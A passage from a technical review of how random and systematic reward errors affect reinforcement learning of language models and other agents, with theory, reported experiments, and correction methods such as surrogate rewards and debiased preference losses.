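where q is the share of answers that the verifier rewards. This makes the kind of error matter as well as J. The table gives α for two verifiers with J = 0.7, one that makes only false positives and one that makes only false negatives.

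| Share of right answers (p) | ρ⁺ = 0.3, ρ⁻ = 0 | ρ⁺ = 0, ρ⁻ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 25% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0.84 | 0.15 |

False positives do the most harm on hard questions. Suppose one answer in a hundred is right. A verifier that accepts every right answer but also 30% of wrong ones will reward the right answer along with about 30 wrong ones. A verifier that makes only false negative errors rewards few answers, but all of them are right. On questions that the model has nearly mastered, false negatives do more harm.

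These are all averages, and a single group of answers can still push training the wrong way. If the verifier rejects right answers with probability 0.2 and accepts wrong ones with probability 0.1, then in about 5% of groups with one right answer and three wrong ones, it rejects the right answer and rewards at least one wrong answer.

### Slower learning, drift and deterioration

To find out what a weaker signal does over a whole training run, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat each question as a small bandit problem. The levers are the model's recurring ways of answering the question, some right and some wrong. With one right and one wrong lever, their equation for the probability p of a right answer is

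$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. The fraction is the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers. The remaining factors make learning slow when the model is nearly always wrong or nearly always right, because its groups then contain little to compare.

Everything in the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether accuracy rises or falls. When J is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100%. When J is zero, right and wrong answers receive the same reward on average, and accuracy only drifts because of random sampling. When J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward than right ones, and accuracy falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches.

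Their rule of thumb is that J = 0.5 doubles the number of steps needed. With equal error rates, this is exact when the model is right half the time, but it underestimates the steps needed at other accuracies. By the same equation, raising accuracy from 10% to 90% at this noise level takes about 2.4 times as many steps as without noise.

The mean-field model replaces the varied results of small groups with their average. It also assumes small updates, fresh answers from the current policy, and error rates that depend only on whether an answer is right. It gives each question its own probabilities, so learning to answer one question cannot help or harm another. The policy must also sometimes answer the question correctly, because the equation predicts no change at p = 0. Under these assumptions, clipping has little effect. Results from real groups scatter around the predicted path, with a spread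 inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

### How a delay becomes a lower score

Researchers usually stop all their runs at the same step. Suppose both error rates are 25%, and a run without noise is just long enough to raise accuracy on a question from 10% to 90%. According to the equation, the noisy run has reached only about 38% by then. Comparing the two runs at that step would show a loss of 52 points, although the noisy run would eventually catch up.

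With a KL penalty, training on noisy rewards may never catch up with training on clean ones. Accuracy settles where the pull towards the reference model balances the push from the reward, so a weaker push leads to a lower final accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise strictly lowers this final accuracy, but that it stays above the reference model's accuracy as long as J is positive.

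The two theories disagree about the size of the loss. Suppose the reference model is right 20% of the time, both error rates are again 25%, and the reward has 20 times the weight of the penalty. Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that accuracy settles at about 95% without noise and 83% with it. El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, which assumes that every update fully solves its optimisation problem, predicts more than 99.9% in both cases. So a weak penalty may explain a large loss or almost none of it, depending on how closely real training resembles each idealisation.

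### Error rates on both sides of zero

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems, eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. They reversed the unit tests' correct verdict on each answer independently, with a chosen probability. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 steps per run, or two passes through the problems. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on the first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

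| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. These experiments cannot show whether the noisy runs would have caught up, and Rad and colleagues say they take no position on that.

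The size of the collapse at J = −0.1 is harder to explain. According to the equation, at the starting accuracy the model should deteriorate less than a third as fast as it learns at J = 0.3 with false positives. That run gained 1.8 points, so this one should have lost around half a point, but it lost nearly 13. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model writes longer answers and reaches the length limit. Their training software gives cut-off answers a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and may lower J further.

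At J = 0.3, false positives reduced learning more than false negatives did. Rad and colleagues cite this as support for their analysis of late training, where the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives and only 1/t if there are. But that analysis predicts that the run with only false positives should do better, and it did worse. The equation does fit the early phase. At an accuracy of 12.8%, it predicts that learning is about 2.3 times as fast with false negatives as with false positives, and the measured gains were 3.2 and 1.8 points. The evidence is still weak, because the 1.4-point difference is only about eight problems, and the model's overall accuracy doesn't show how much the problems differ in difficulty.

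### The same noise in five models

El Mansouri and colleagues also flipped each answer's reward independently, but they used mathematics problems and several models. They trained two models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and three on the harder MATH benchmark. All used Dr. GRPO, so in theory the average gradient should scale with J alone. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. The error rates were 0.1 and 0.2 for J = 0.7, and 0.3 and 0.4 for J = 0.3.

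| Model | Task | No noise | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 24.9 |

The largest loss was 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at J = 0.1, and the smallest was 0.2 points, for Llama-3.2-3B at J = 0.3. Qwen3-4B scored almost the same as Llama-3.2-3B without noise but lost more than half its accuracy at J = 0.3. Llama-3.2-3B also did better with more noise. Perhaps training had added little to its score even without noise, so there was little to lose, but the theory gives no reason to expect this model to differ from the others.

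Part of the loss in all five models may come from the training setup. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs used a fixed number of passes through the data, a KL penalty and no ratio clipping. When El Mansouri and colleagues restored clipping in a short test, the noisy baseline rose by about 6 points. Clipping should hardly matter when updates are small, so this gain suggests that the updates were too large for the mean-field approximation. El Mansouri and colleagues also recovered part of the loss with a correction that uses the estimated error rates to undo the scaling.

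### Flipping one answer or the whole group

A verifier can also make the same mistake about every answer to a question. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared such shared errors with independent ones. They trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset, with 16 answers per problem and no KL penalty. Each problem had three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests the program passed.

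Flipping a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r. The group mean changes in the same way and the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. In the earlier group with advantages of +1.73 and three times −0.58, the right answer would get −1.73 and each wrong one +0.58. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is

$$(1-f)A + f(-A) = (1-2f)A$$

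Both error rates equal f, so the factor 1 − 2f equals J. The standard deviation adds no further loss here, unlike when errors occur separately for each answer.

Independent errors also create reward differences between answers that deserve the same reward. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are right. If an error flips the whole group's rewards to 0, the group still has no effect on training. If the verifier wrongly rejects just one answer, that answer gets an advantage of about −3.9 and the others get about +0.26. At an error rate of 10%, at least one answer is wrongly rejected in about four out of five such groups. These effects cancel out over many groups, but they make each update less reliable.

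Plesner and colleagues tried four versions of the noise, each with a 10% chance of a flip. The table gives the best score on 90 validation problems, measured as the average share of tests passed, with the number of runs in brackets.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no noise) | 0.900 (4) | 0.905 (3) |
| All tests for the whole group | 0.891 (6) | 0.900 (3) |
| One test for the whole group | 0.893 (2) | 0.891 (1) |
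| All tests for one answer | 0.864 (2) | 0.866 (1) |
| One test for one answer | 0.854 (2) | 0.875 (1) |

Errors shared by the group lowered scores by at most 1.4 points, while separate errors lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6. The pattern held in both models, which makes it more believable, but most settings were run only once or twice.

The evidence on whole-group flips is better because it comes from three to six runs of Qwen3 8B at each rate. The model's best score was 0.896 with 20% of groups flipped, 0.880 with 30% and 0.817 with 40%. At 20%, the difference from noise-free training has a confidence interval of −2.0 to +1.2 points, so a small loss remains possible. Flipping 40% of groups mainly made the model less reliable. It passed all three tests at the first attempt on 75.6% of problems, compared with 81.4% for the model trained without noise, but it solved as many problems as that model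 when given 16 attempts.

At 50% noise, where J is zero and the theory predicts drift, Qwen3 8B still improved from 0.487 before training to 0.599. The noise did not affect one part of the reward, a penalty of 0.25 for answers without a properly marked block of code. The model could therefore still learn to finish its answers in the right format, which alone raises its score.

In another experiment, one random decision per group determined whether all correct answers were marked wrong, and a second, independent decision determined whether all wrong answers were marked right. If only one of these errors occurs, all answers get the same reward and the group has no effect on training. If both occur, the advantages reverse. Swapping the two error rates does not change the probabilities of these outcomes, so the experiment cannot show which kind of error is worse. It does show that J does not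 capture everything that affects learning. With both rates at 50%, the model reached 0.781, compared with 0.599 when a single decision flipped every reward in a group. J is zero in both designs, but the first removes the training signal from half of the groups and reverses it in a quarter, while the second reverses it in half. The higher score comes from a single random seed, though.

Plesner and colleagues also tried whole-group flips on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen3 8B scored 60.0% after training without noise and 60.3% after training with 30% of groups flipped. This is weak evidence about how much noise the model could tolerate, because training without noise had added only 6 points and they ran each setting once.

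### Why similar error rates led to different losses

The most striking tolerance of reward errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025). In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, they flipped the rewards for whole questions and trained with PPO. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.85% without noise. The noise lowered the final score by about 4 points at a J of only 0.2, whereas El Mansouri and colleagues' Qwen3-4B lost 27 points at the higher J of 0.3.

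The results conflict much less when compared by the share of the normal improvement that each model kept. Lv and colleagues' model kept about 95% at J = 0.2, and Plesner and colleagues' kept about 80% at the same J. Rad and colleagues' model kept 73% at J = 0.7, and 40% or 23% at J = 0.3, depending on the kind of error. Rad and colleagues' shares are close to J, as one would expect if training stopped while accuracy was still climbing. They went through their problems twice, whereas Plesner and colleagues went through theirs about 33 times in the first 260 steps, with new errors each time, so Plesner and colleagues' model had far longer to make up the delay.

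The experiments also differ in the unit of noise. In both cases where training tolerated the noise, all answers to a question shared the same error, so the comparison between them was either preserved or reversed. With 40% of questions flipped, three questions push the model towards right answers for every two that push it away, and all of them change the same parameters. No experiment has varied the length of training and the unit of noise separately, so how much each contributes to the difference is unknown.

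Some studies that seem to disagree tested non-random errors. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered scores by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Such errors reward mistakes that the model already tends to make, so they don't cancel out as random flips do.

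The theory does not explain some other results. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4 and Qwen2.5-7B tolerated more. One possible reason is that a run of bad updates can make a weak model lose its few right answers, leaving nothing to reinforce. An equation for averages cannot represent this. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, random errors mostly just delayed learning, but an OLMo model ended with lower performance when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. Some Qwen models have even improved when trained on completely random rewards, and researchers still dispute why.

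Reward errors can also harm performance beyond the training task, which a theory that treats every question separately cannot describe. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) in which the noise included random and format-dependent errors. Without a correction, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

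## Correcting rewards and human preferences with estimated error rates

Random errors shrink the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to J. A designer who knows the two error rates can restore the gap to 1 by adjusting each reward before using it in training. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) derives this correction from a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each observed reward given each true reward.

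### Inverting the confusion matrix

For a verifier that answers only yes or no, the matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\rho^+ & \rho^+ \\ \rho^- & 1-\rho^- \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row of the matrix is for wrong answers and the bottom row is for right ones. The columns are for observed rewards of 0 and 1. The determinant is J.

The correction replaces an observed 0 with some number x₀ and an observed 1 with some number x₁. Wrong answers should average 0 and right answers should average 1:

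$$(1-\rho^+)\,x_0 + \rho^+ x_1 = 0, \qquad \rho^- x_0 + (1-\rho^-)\,x_1 = 1$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives J(x₁ − x₀) = 1, so the two numbers must lie 1/J apart. The first equation then gives x₀ = −ρ⁺/J. A single formula covers both cases:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}$$

Wang and colleagues call this a surrogate reward. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6. An observed 1 becomes 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and an observed 0 becomes −0.1/0.6, or about −0.167. A right answer gets the higher value with probability 0.7 and a wrong answer gets it with probability 0.1, so their average rewards are exactly 1 and 0.

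The same method works for any finite number of reward levels, as long as the matrix has an inverse. With more than two levels, the correction can change which action looks best. Suppose rewards can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and a faulty sensor turns a true 1 into a 0 six times out of ten but makes no other errors. An action worth 1 then has an average observed reward of 0.4, so an agent that trusts the sensor prefers an action worth 0.5. The correction turns each observed 1 into 2.5, which brings the average back to 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.

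With two reward levels and a single step, the correction cannot change the ranking of actions, because it shifts and stretches all rewards in the same way. It can matter when the agent controls the length of the task. Suppose a game ends when the agent reaches a goal worth 1, and the sensor wrongly shows a 1 on 10% of other steps. Wandering for 50 steps then earns 5 on average, more than the 1 for finishing. After the correction, wandering earns 0 on average.

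Wang and colleagues report that surrogate rewards raised PPO's average score on five Atari video games by 84.6% when the error rate was 10%, and by 80.8% when it was 30%. In some tests, the agent trained on surrogate rewards did better than one trained on the true rewards. The researchers suspect the leftover noise made the agent explore more.

### The price of a small J

The corrected reward is right on average, but individual corrected rewards become more extreme as J shrinks. For an error rate ρ, the observed reward has variance ρ(1 − ρ), and dividing by J raises this to ρ(1 − ρ)/J². The table assumes equal error rates.

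| Each error rate | J | Observed 1 becomes | Observed 0 becomes | Variance | 1/J² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.31 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 6.00 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 24.75 | 100 |

The last column comes from a theorem by Wang and colleagues about a version of Q-learning. To guarantee a given accuracy, the algorithm needs at most about 1/J² times as many samples as it would with true rewards. The correction enlarges the signal and the noise by the same factor, so it doesn't add to the uncertainty. But it makes each update larger, which can destabilise training if the learning rate stays the same. Wang and colleagues suggest blending the corrected reward with the observed one, which reduces variance but adds some bias.

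### Where the error rates come from

Designers rarely know the error rates in advance, so Wang and colleagues estimate them by majority vote. The agent records every reward for the same action in the same state, treats the most common one as true, and counts the others as errors. If an action has returned 1 seven times and 0 three times, the agent treats 1 as the true reward and counts three false negatives. The method requires the true reward to be the same every time, because otherwise a noisy sensor could produce the same record as an action that succeeds seven times out of ten.

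Majority voting also requires errors that vary from one check to the next. A program that compares text rejects "0.5" every time if the answer key has "1/2", so the vote is unanimous and the estimated error rate is zero.

A set of answers with trusted labels avoids this problem. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues used such a set to measure the error rates of the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. The model accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Correcting for the measured error rates of real reward models improved mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points.

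The set has to be larger when J is small. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers and the error rates from the first example, the estimate of J is 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.05. If both error rates are 45%, the estimate is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.07, so the corrected rewards could easily be several times too large.

### Backward and forward corrections in GRPO

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the surrogate reward to language models and calls it the backward correction. The correction has no effect if GRPO uses the corrected rewards directly. Suppose the observed rewards in a group are 1, 0, 0 and 0. With J = 0.6 and ρ⁺ = 0.1, they become 1.5, −0.167, −0.167 and −0.167. GRPO subtracts the mean, which removes the shift, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scaling.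 The advantages are therefore +1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as without the correction.

The correction therefore has to act after this normalisation or replace it. Cai and colleagues replace it by subtracting the average corrected reward of the group's other answers from each answer's corrected reward. They use the result as the advantage, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the accepted answer has an advantage of 1.5 + 0.167 = 1.67, and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.56.

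Their forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It uses the advantage

$$w = \tilde r - (1-\rho^-)$$

With a false negative rate of ρ⁻ = 0.3, an accepted answer gets +0.3 and a rejected one gets −0.7. Right answers average 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Wrong answers, with a false positive rate of 0.1, average 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, which is −J. Training makes wrong answers less likely, and right answers gain the probability that the wrong ones lose. Because the formula does not divide by J, the advantages stay small however noisy the verifier is.

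The forward correction subtracts 1 − ρ⁻, the average observed reward of a right answer, from every observed reward. This is a constant baseline, which has no effect on the average gradient, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. Training on the observed rewards alone would therefore change the model in the same direction on average, without any estimate of ρ⁻. The correction does change how training treats particular groups of answers. If the verifier rejects every answer in a group, GRPO learns nothing from it, while the forward correction gives every answer −0.7 when ρ⁻ is 0.3.

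Their tests with wrong estimates fit this reading. The actual false negative rate was 20%, and the forward correction worked about equally well with estimates between 10% and 30%. The backward correction performed worse when they overestimated the error rates, because it then divided by too small a number.

### Gains with artificial and real errors

Cai and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, the backward and forward corrections both did better than uncorrected training and came close to training without noise. They also prevented a drop in Llama-3.2-3B's score on the science benchmark ARC-C, which was 73.8 with the backward correction, 74.2 with the forward correction and 43.9 with neither.

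In a harder test, the verifier's errors depended on the answer's format. It accepted 20% of wrong answers, and rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six benchmarks before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

These gains are larger than the theory of random errors can explain. J was at least 0.35 for every format, so uncorrected training should have improved the model slowly instead of making it worse. The corrected runs also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which may account for part of the gain. No comparison in the paper's tables separates the effect of this omission from that of the correction.

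For the errors of a real rule-based checker, Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training by means of appeals. They sent a random tenth of the rejected answers to TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that judges answers. If TinyV accepts F of these answers, q is the share of rejected answers sent to it, and the rule checker accepted A answers, the estimate is

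$$\hat\rho^- = \frac{F/q}{F/q + A}$$

Suppose the rule checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 624. About 62 of the rejected answers go to TinyV, which accepts 10. That suggests about 100 of the 624 were right, so the checker missed 100 out of 500 right answers, or 20%. The running estimate changes gradually because each new batch's figure gets a weight of one tenth.

The table gives average scores on the six benchmarks. "Appeals" means that TinyV's verdicts only changed the rewards of the answers sent to it. In the last column, the verdicts also supplied the estimate for the forward correction.

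| Model | Before training | Rule checker | Language-model judge | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction improved on the plain rule checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. When each model had eight attempts per problem, the advantage disappeared for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. Appeals alone lowered the score of three models, although they were meant to accept right answers that the rule checker had rejected. TinyV may have accepted wrong answers too. Gupta and Joshi point out that its developers have not reported its false positive rate.

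Such mistakes can also make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose a weak model gets only 20 answers out of 1,024 right, the rule checker judges all of them correctly, and TinyV accepts 5% of wrong answers. About 100 answers go to appeal, and TinyV accepts five. The formula then estimates that the checker missed 50 right answers out of 70, a false negative rate of 71%, although the true rate is zero.

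Something similar may have happened in the real runs. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TinyV rechecked about 9.3% of all answers and accepted 27% of those. If the rechecked answers were a tenth of those the rule checker rejected, the rule checker rejected about 93% of all answers, and the formula gives a false negative rate of nearly 80%. Yet a rule-based checker that Cai and colleagues examined on MATH-500 wrongly rejected only 52 of 500 answers. The training problems were different, so the comparison is rough, but an estimate this high casts doubt on how well TinyV measured the error rate.

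### Predicting the reward from the situation

The surrogate reward depends only on the observed reward, so it doesn't use what the agent has learned about similar situations. In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) use that information. They divide the range of rewards into intervals and train a network, the reward critic, to predict how often the observed reward falls in each interval for a given state, action and next state. The agent then learns from the critic's corrected reward.

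Suppose rewards from 0 to 10 are divided into intervals of length 1, and the agent observes a reward of 7.3 when the critic predicts that 3 to 4 is the most likely interval. The method moves the reward down four intervals, to 3.3. It doesn't need to be given a confusion matrix, and it can handle errors that change which policy looks best. But the true interval must appear more often than any single false one.

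That condition is easier to meet with many intervals. If there are ten intervals and 70% of rewards move to a random other interval, the true interval still appears 30% of the time, while each false one appears about 8% of the time. With only two possible rewards, the same error rate would make the critic choose the wrong reward.

Training penalises the critic more for predicting an interval far from the correct one than for predicting a nearby one. This helps early on, when good rewards are so rare that an ordinary classifier would always predict the common poor ones. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the extra penalty raised the average score from 852 to 2,127. A more general version also estimates the range of rewards and the number of intervals. It estimates the number by training several critics with different numbers of intervals and finding the point at which adding more intervals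 stops raising the prediction error.

Chen and colleagues tested four simulated robots, each with three different numbers of intervals and four error rates between 10% and 70%. In 44 of these 48 settings, the general critic achieved the best score or came within 5% of it, compared with 12 for the best existing method that needed no prior information. Even with the true confusion matrix, the surrogate reward did worse than uncorrected PPO on two robots. One likely reason is that it doesn't use the robot's situation, which can indicate whether a reward is plausible. The general critic also did worse than uncorrected PPO on HalfCheetah when the noise replaced some rewards with random values between −1 and 1, scoring 2,332 compared with 2,779.

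The critic also learns systematic errors as if they were true rewards, such as the reward of 1 that the household robot's sensor always shows in the shower.

### A vision model as judge

Computer-use agents carry out tasks by looking at a screen, clicking and typing. Most desktop programs have no built-in signal that a task is complete, so *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) uses a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to judge from the instruction and the final screenshot whether the agent succeeded. Sumyk and Kosovan measured the model's errors on a third of their tasks, which they labelled and kept out of training.

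The judge's reliability depended on the operating system. On Linux, it rejected about half of the completed tasks and approved about a quarter of the failed ones, which gives a J of about 0.23. The correction turns its approvals into rewards of about 3.3 and its rejections into rewards of about −1.1.

The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed, in per cent.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
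|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| One model for all systems, raw rewards | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| One model for all systems, corrected rewards | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| A model for each system, raw rewards | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| A model for each system, corrected rewards | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

Corrected rewards did better in every comparison. The average gain was 5.1 points for the separate models but only 1.6 points for the shared one, the opposite of what one would expect from the theory. Within one operating system, the correction shifts and stretches all rewards equally, which Sumyk and Kosovan note should not matter on average. In a shared model, it also removes differences in the judge's errors across the three operating systems, so it should help more. They report only one success rate for each setting, so chance may explain part of the pattern. Larger rewards may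 also have changed the size of PPO's updates.

Sumyk and Kosovan warn that the measured error rates may become outdated as the agent improves and produces screens that the judge handles differently. A final screenshot can also hide a mistake, for example by showing that the agent sent an email but not who received it.

### Preferences with flipped labels

Many qualities of an answer, such as clarity, have no answer key. Developers often ask people to compare two answers instead, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B depends on the difference in reward:

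$$p = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A difference of 2.2 gives a preference of 0.90. Now suppose a random share ε of the labels comes out reversed, perhaps because people click the wrong button. The observed preference is

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

With ε = 0.2, a true preference probability of 0.90 appears as 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74. The same equation applies to a verifier whose two error rates both equal ε, with J = 1 − 2ε.

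A reward model trained on these labels still ranks A above B, but it learns a difference of 1.05 instead of 2.20. Large differences shrink more than small ones, which makes the comparisons inconsistent with each other. If A beats B by 2.20 and B beats C by 2.20, A should beat C by 4.40. The noisy comparisons give 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34, and no set of three rewards fits all three differences.

Wang and colleagues based their surrogate on a method for training classifiers with wrong labels, and the same method works for preferences. Let d = r_A − r_B. The ordinary loss is ℓ_A = −log σ(d) for a label that prefers A, and ℓ_B = −log σ(−d) for one that prefers B. The debiased loss for a label that prefers A is

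$$\tilde\ell_A = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_A - \varepsilon\,\ell_B}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

and the loss for B swaps the letters. To check it, suppose the correct label is A. The model sees A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, so the average loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2\ell_A - \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\ell_B + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\ell_B - \varepsilon^2\ell_A}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell_A$$

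The terms in ℓ_B cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, so on average the model trains as if every label were correct.

Since ℓ_B − ℓ_A = d, this loss simplifies to −log σ(d) − εd/(1 − 2ε), which has no lower limit. If a pair appears only once in the data, the model can reduce the loss forever by increasing the difference in reward, so training needs a penalty on large rewards or early stopping.

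Another option is to keep the ordinary form of the loss but have the model predict the noisy label, using −log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(d)). With enough data this leads to the same rewards, but it treats surprising labels very differently. The table shows how strongly a single label favoring A pushes d up when ε is 0.2.

| Model's current probability that A is better | Ordinary loss | Debiased loss | Loss that predicts the noisy label |
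|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.32 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

The debiased loss changes the model most when a label contradicts the model's prediction, and if that label is wrong, other labels have to cancel its effect. Training the model to predict the noisy label gives a contradicting label almost no weight, treating it as a probable error. This is safer when the model is already good, but a model that starts with a confident mistake will be slow to correct it.

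Both losses need a value for ε, which the preferences alone may not provide. For a single pair, an observed preference of 0.74 fits a true preference of 0.90 with 20% of labels flipped, 0.80 with 10% flipped, or 0.74 with none flipped. To estimate ε, developers can add pairs with an obvious answer and count the mistakes, although people probably make fewer mistakes on those than on difficult pairs.

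### Filtering suspect labels

A program can also try to find and remove the wrong labels. Li, Das and Taylor (2024) do this in *CANDERE-COACH*, where the labels come from a teacher who approves or disapproves of an agent's individual actions. The agent never observes a reward and instead uses the teacher's +1 or −1 as the advantage.

The method first trains a classifier on a small set of correct labels to predict whether the teacher would approve of an action. It then compares the labels in each new batch of feedback with the classifier's predictions. If 40% of labels are wrong, it keeps the 60% that fit best. Of the other 40%, it reverses some of the labels that fit worst and discards the rest. Both the agent and the classifier then learn from the cleaned batch.

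Li and colleagues report that agents using a filter learned with up to 40% of the feedback reversed, and did clearly better than agents using the same learning method without the filter. They tested the agents on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and finding a key to open a door, and ran each experiment ten times. The feedback came from a program that flipped its labels at random, and the method was given the flip rate.

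Filtering helped because feedback was scarce. When Li and colleagues allowed unlimited feedback, the ordinary method also learned to balance the pole with 40% of the labels wrong. At that error rate, 1/J² is 25, so averaging out the errors takes many more labels. A classifier that recognises similar situations can avoid the need for many of those extra labels.

Filtering assumes that each action has one correct label, which is often untrue of preferences. If 60% of people honestly prefer A and 40% prefer B, a filter that removes the less common label would make A look like everyone's choice. The debiased loss, with ε set to zero, would preserve the 60–40 split. The filter can also reinforce its own mistakes, because the classifier learns from labels that it has selected or reversed.

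### When errors depend on the answers compared

A single flip rate poorly describes raters who make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. Suppose raters make no mistakes on half of the pairs, but on the other half the worse answer is longer and they reverse 40% of the labels. The average flip rate is 20%. A true preference of 0.90 appears as 0.90 in the first half and 0.58 in the second. Correcting both with ε = 0.2 gives 1.17 and 0.63. The first exceeds 1, which no probability can, so minimizing the debiased loss increases the difference in reward without limit. The second is still far below 0.90, so the reward model continues to undervalue short answers.

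*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026), cited by Gupta and Joshi, found that noise that depended on features of the compared behaviour seriously harmed a leading noise-robust method in some settings. In those settings, a method with no explicit defence against noise often did better. A denoising method that expects random errors may treat consistent mistakes as reliable labels and discard the correct labels that contradict them.

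### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

Corrections based on average error rates fail most clearly when the answer key contains mistakes that the model also tends to make. Suppose the key for the arithmetic question lists 79.647 instead of the correct answer, 79.637. The model gives the correct answer 50% of the time, 79.647 20% of the time and another wrong answer 30% of the time. The verifier rejects every right answer and accepts 40% of the wrong ones, so J for this question is 1 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.4.

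If one question in five has such a key and the model does equally well on all of them, the overall error rates are 8% for false positives and 20% for false negatives, so J is 0.72. The backward correction turns an observed 1 into 1.28 and an observed 0 into −0.11. On the affected question, 79.647 gets 1.28 and the right answer gets −0.11. The correction strengthens the incentive to give the wrong answer, even though both error rates are exactly right.

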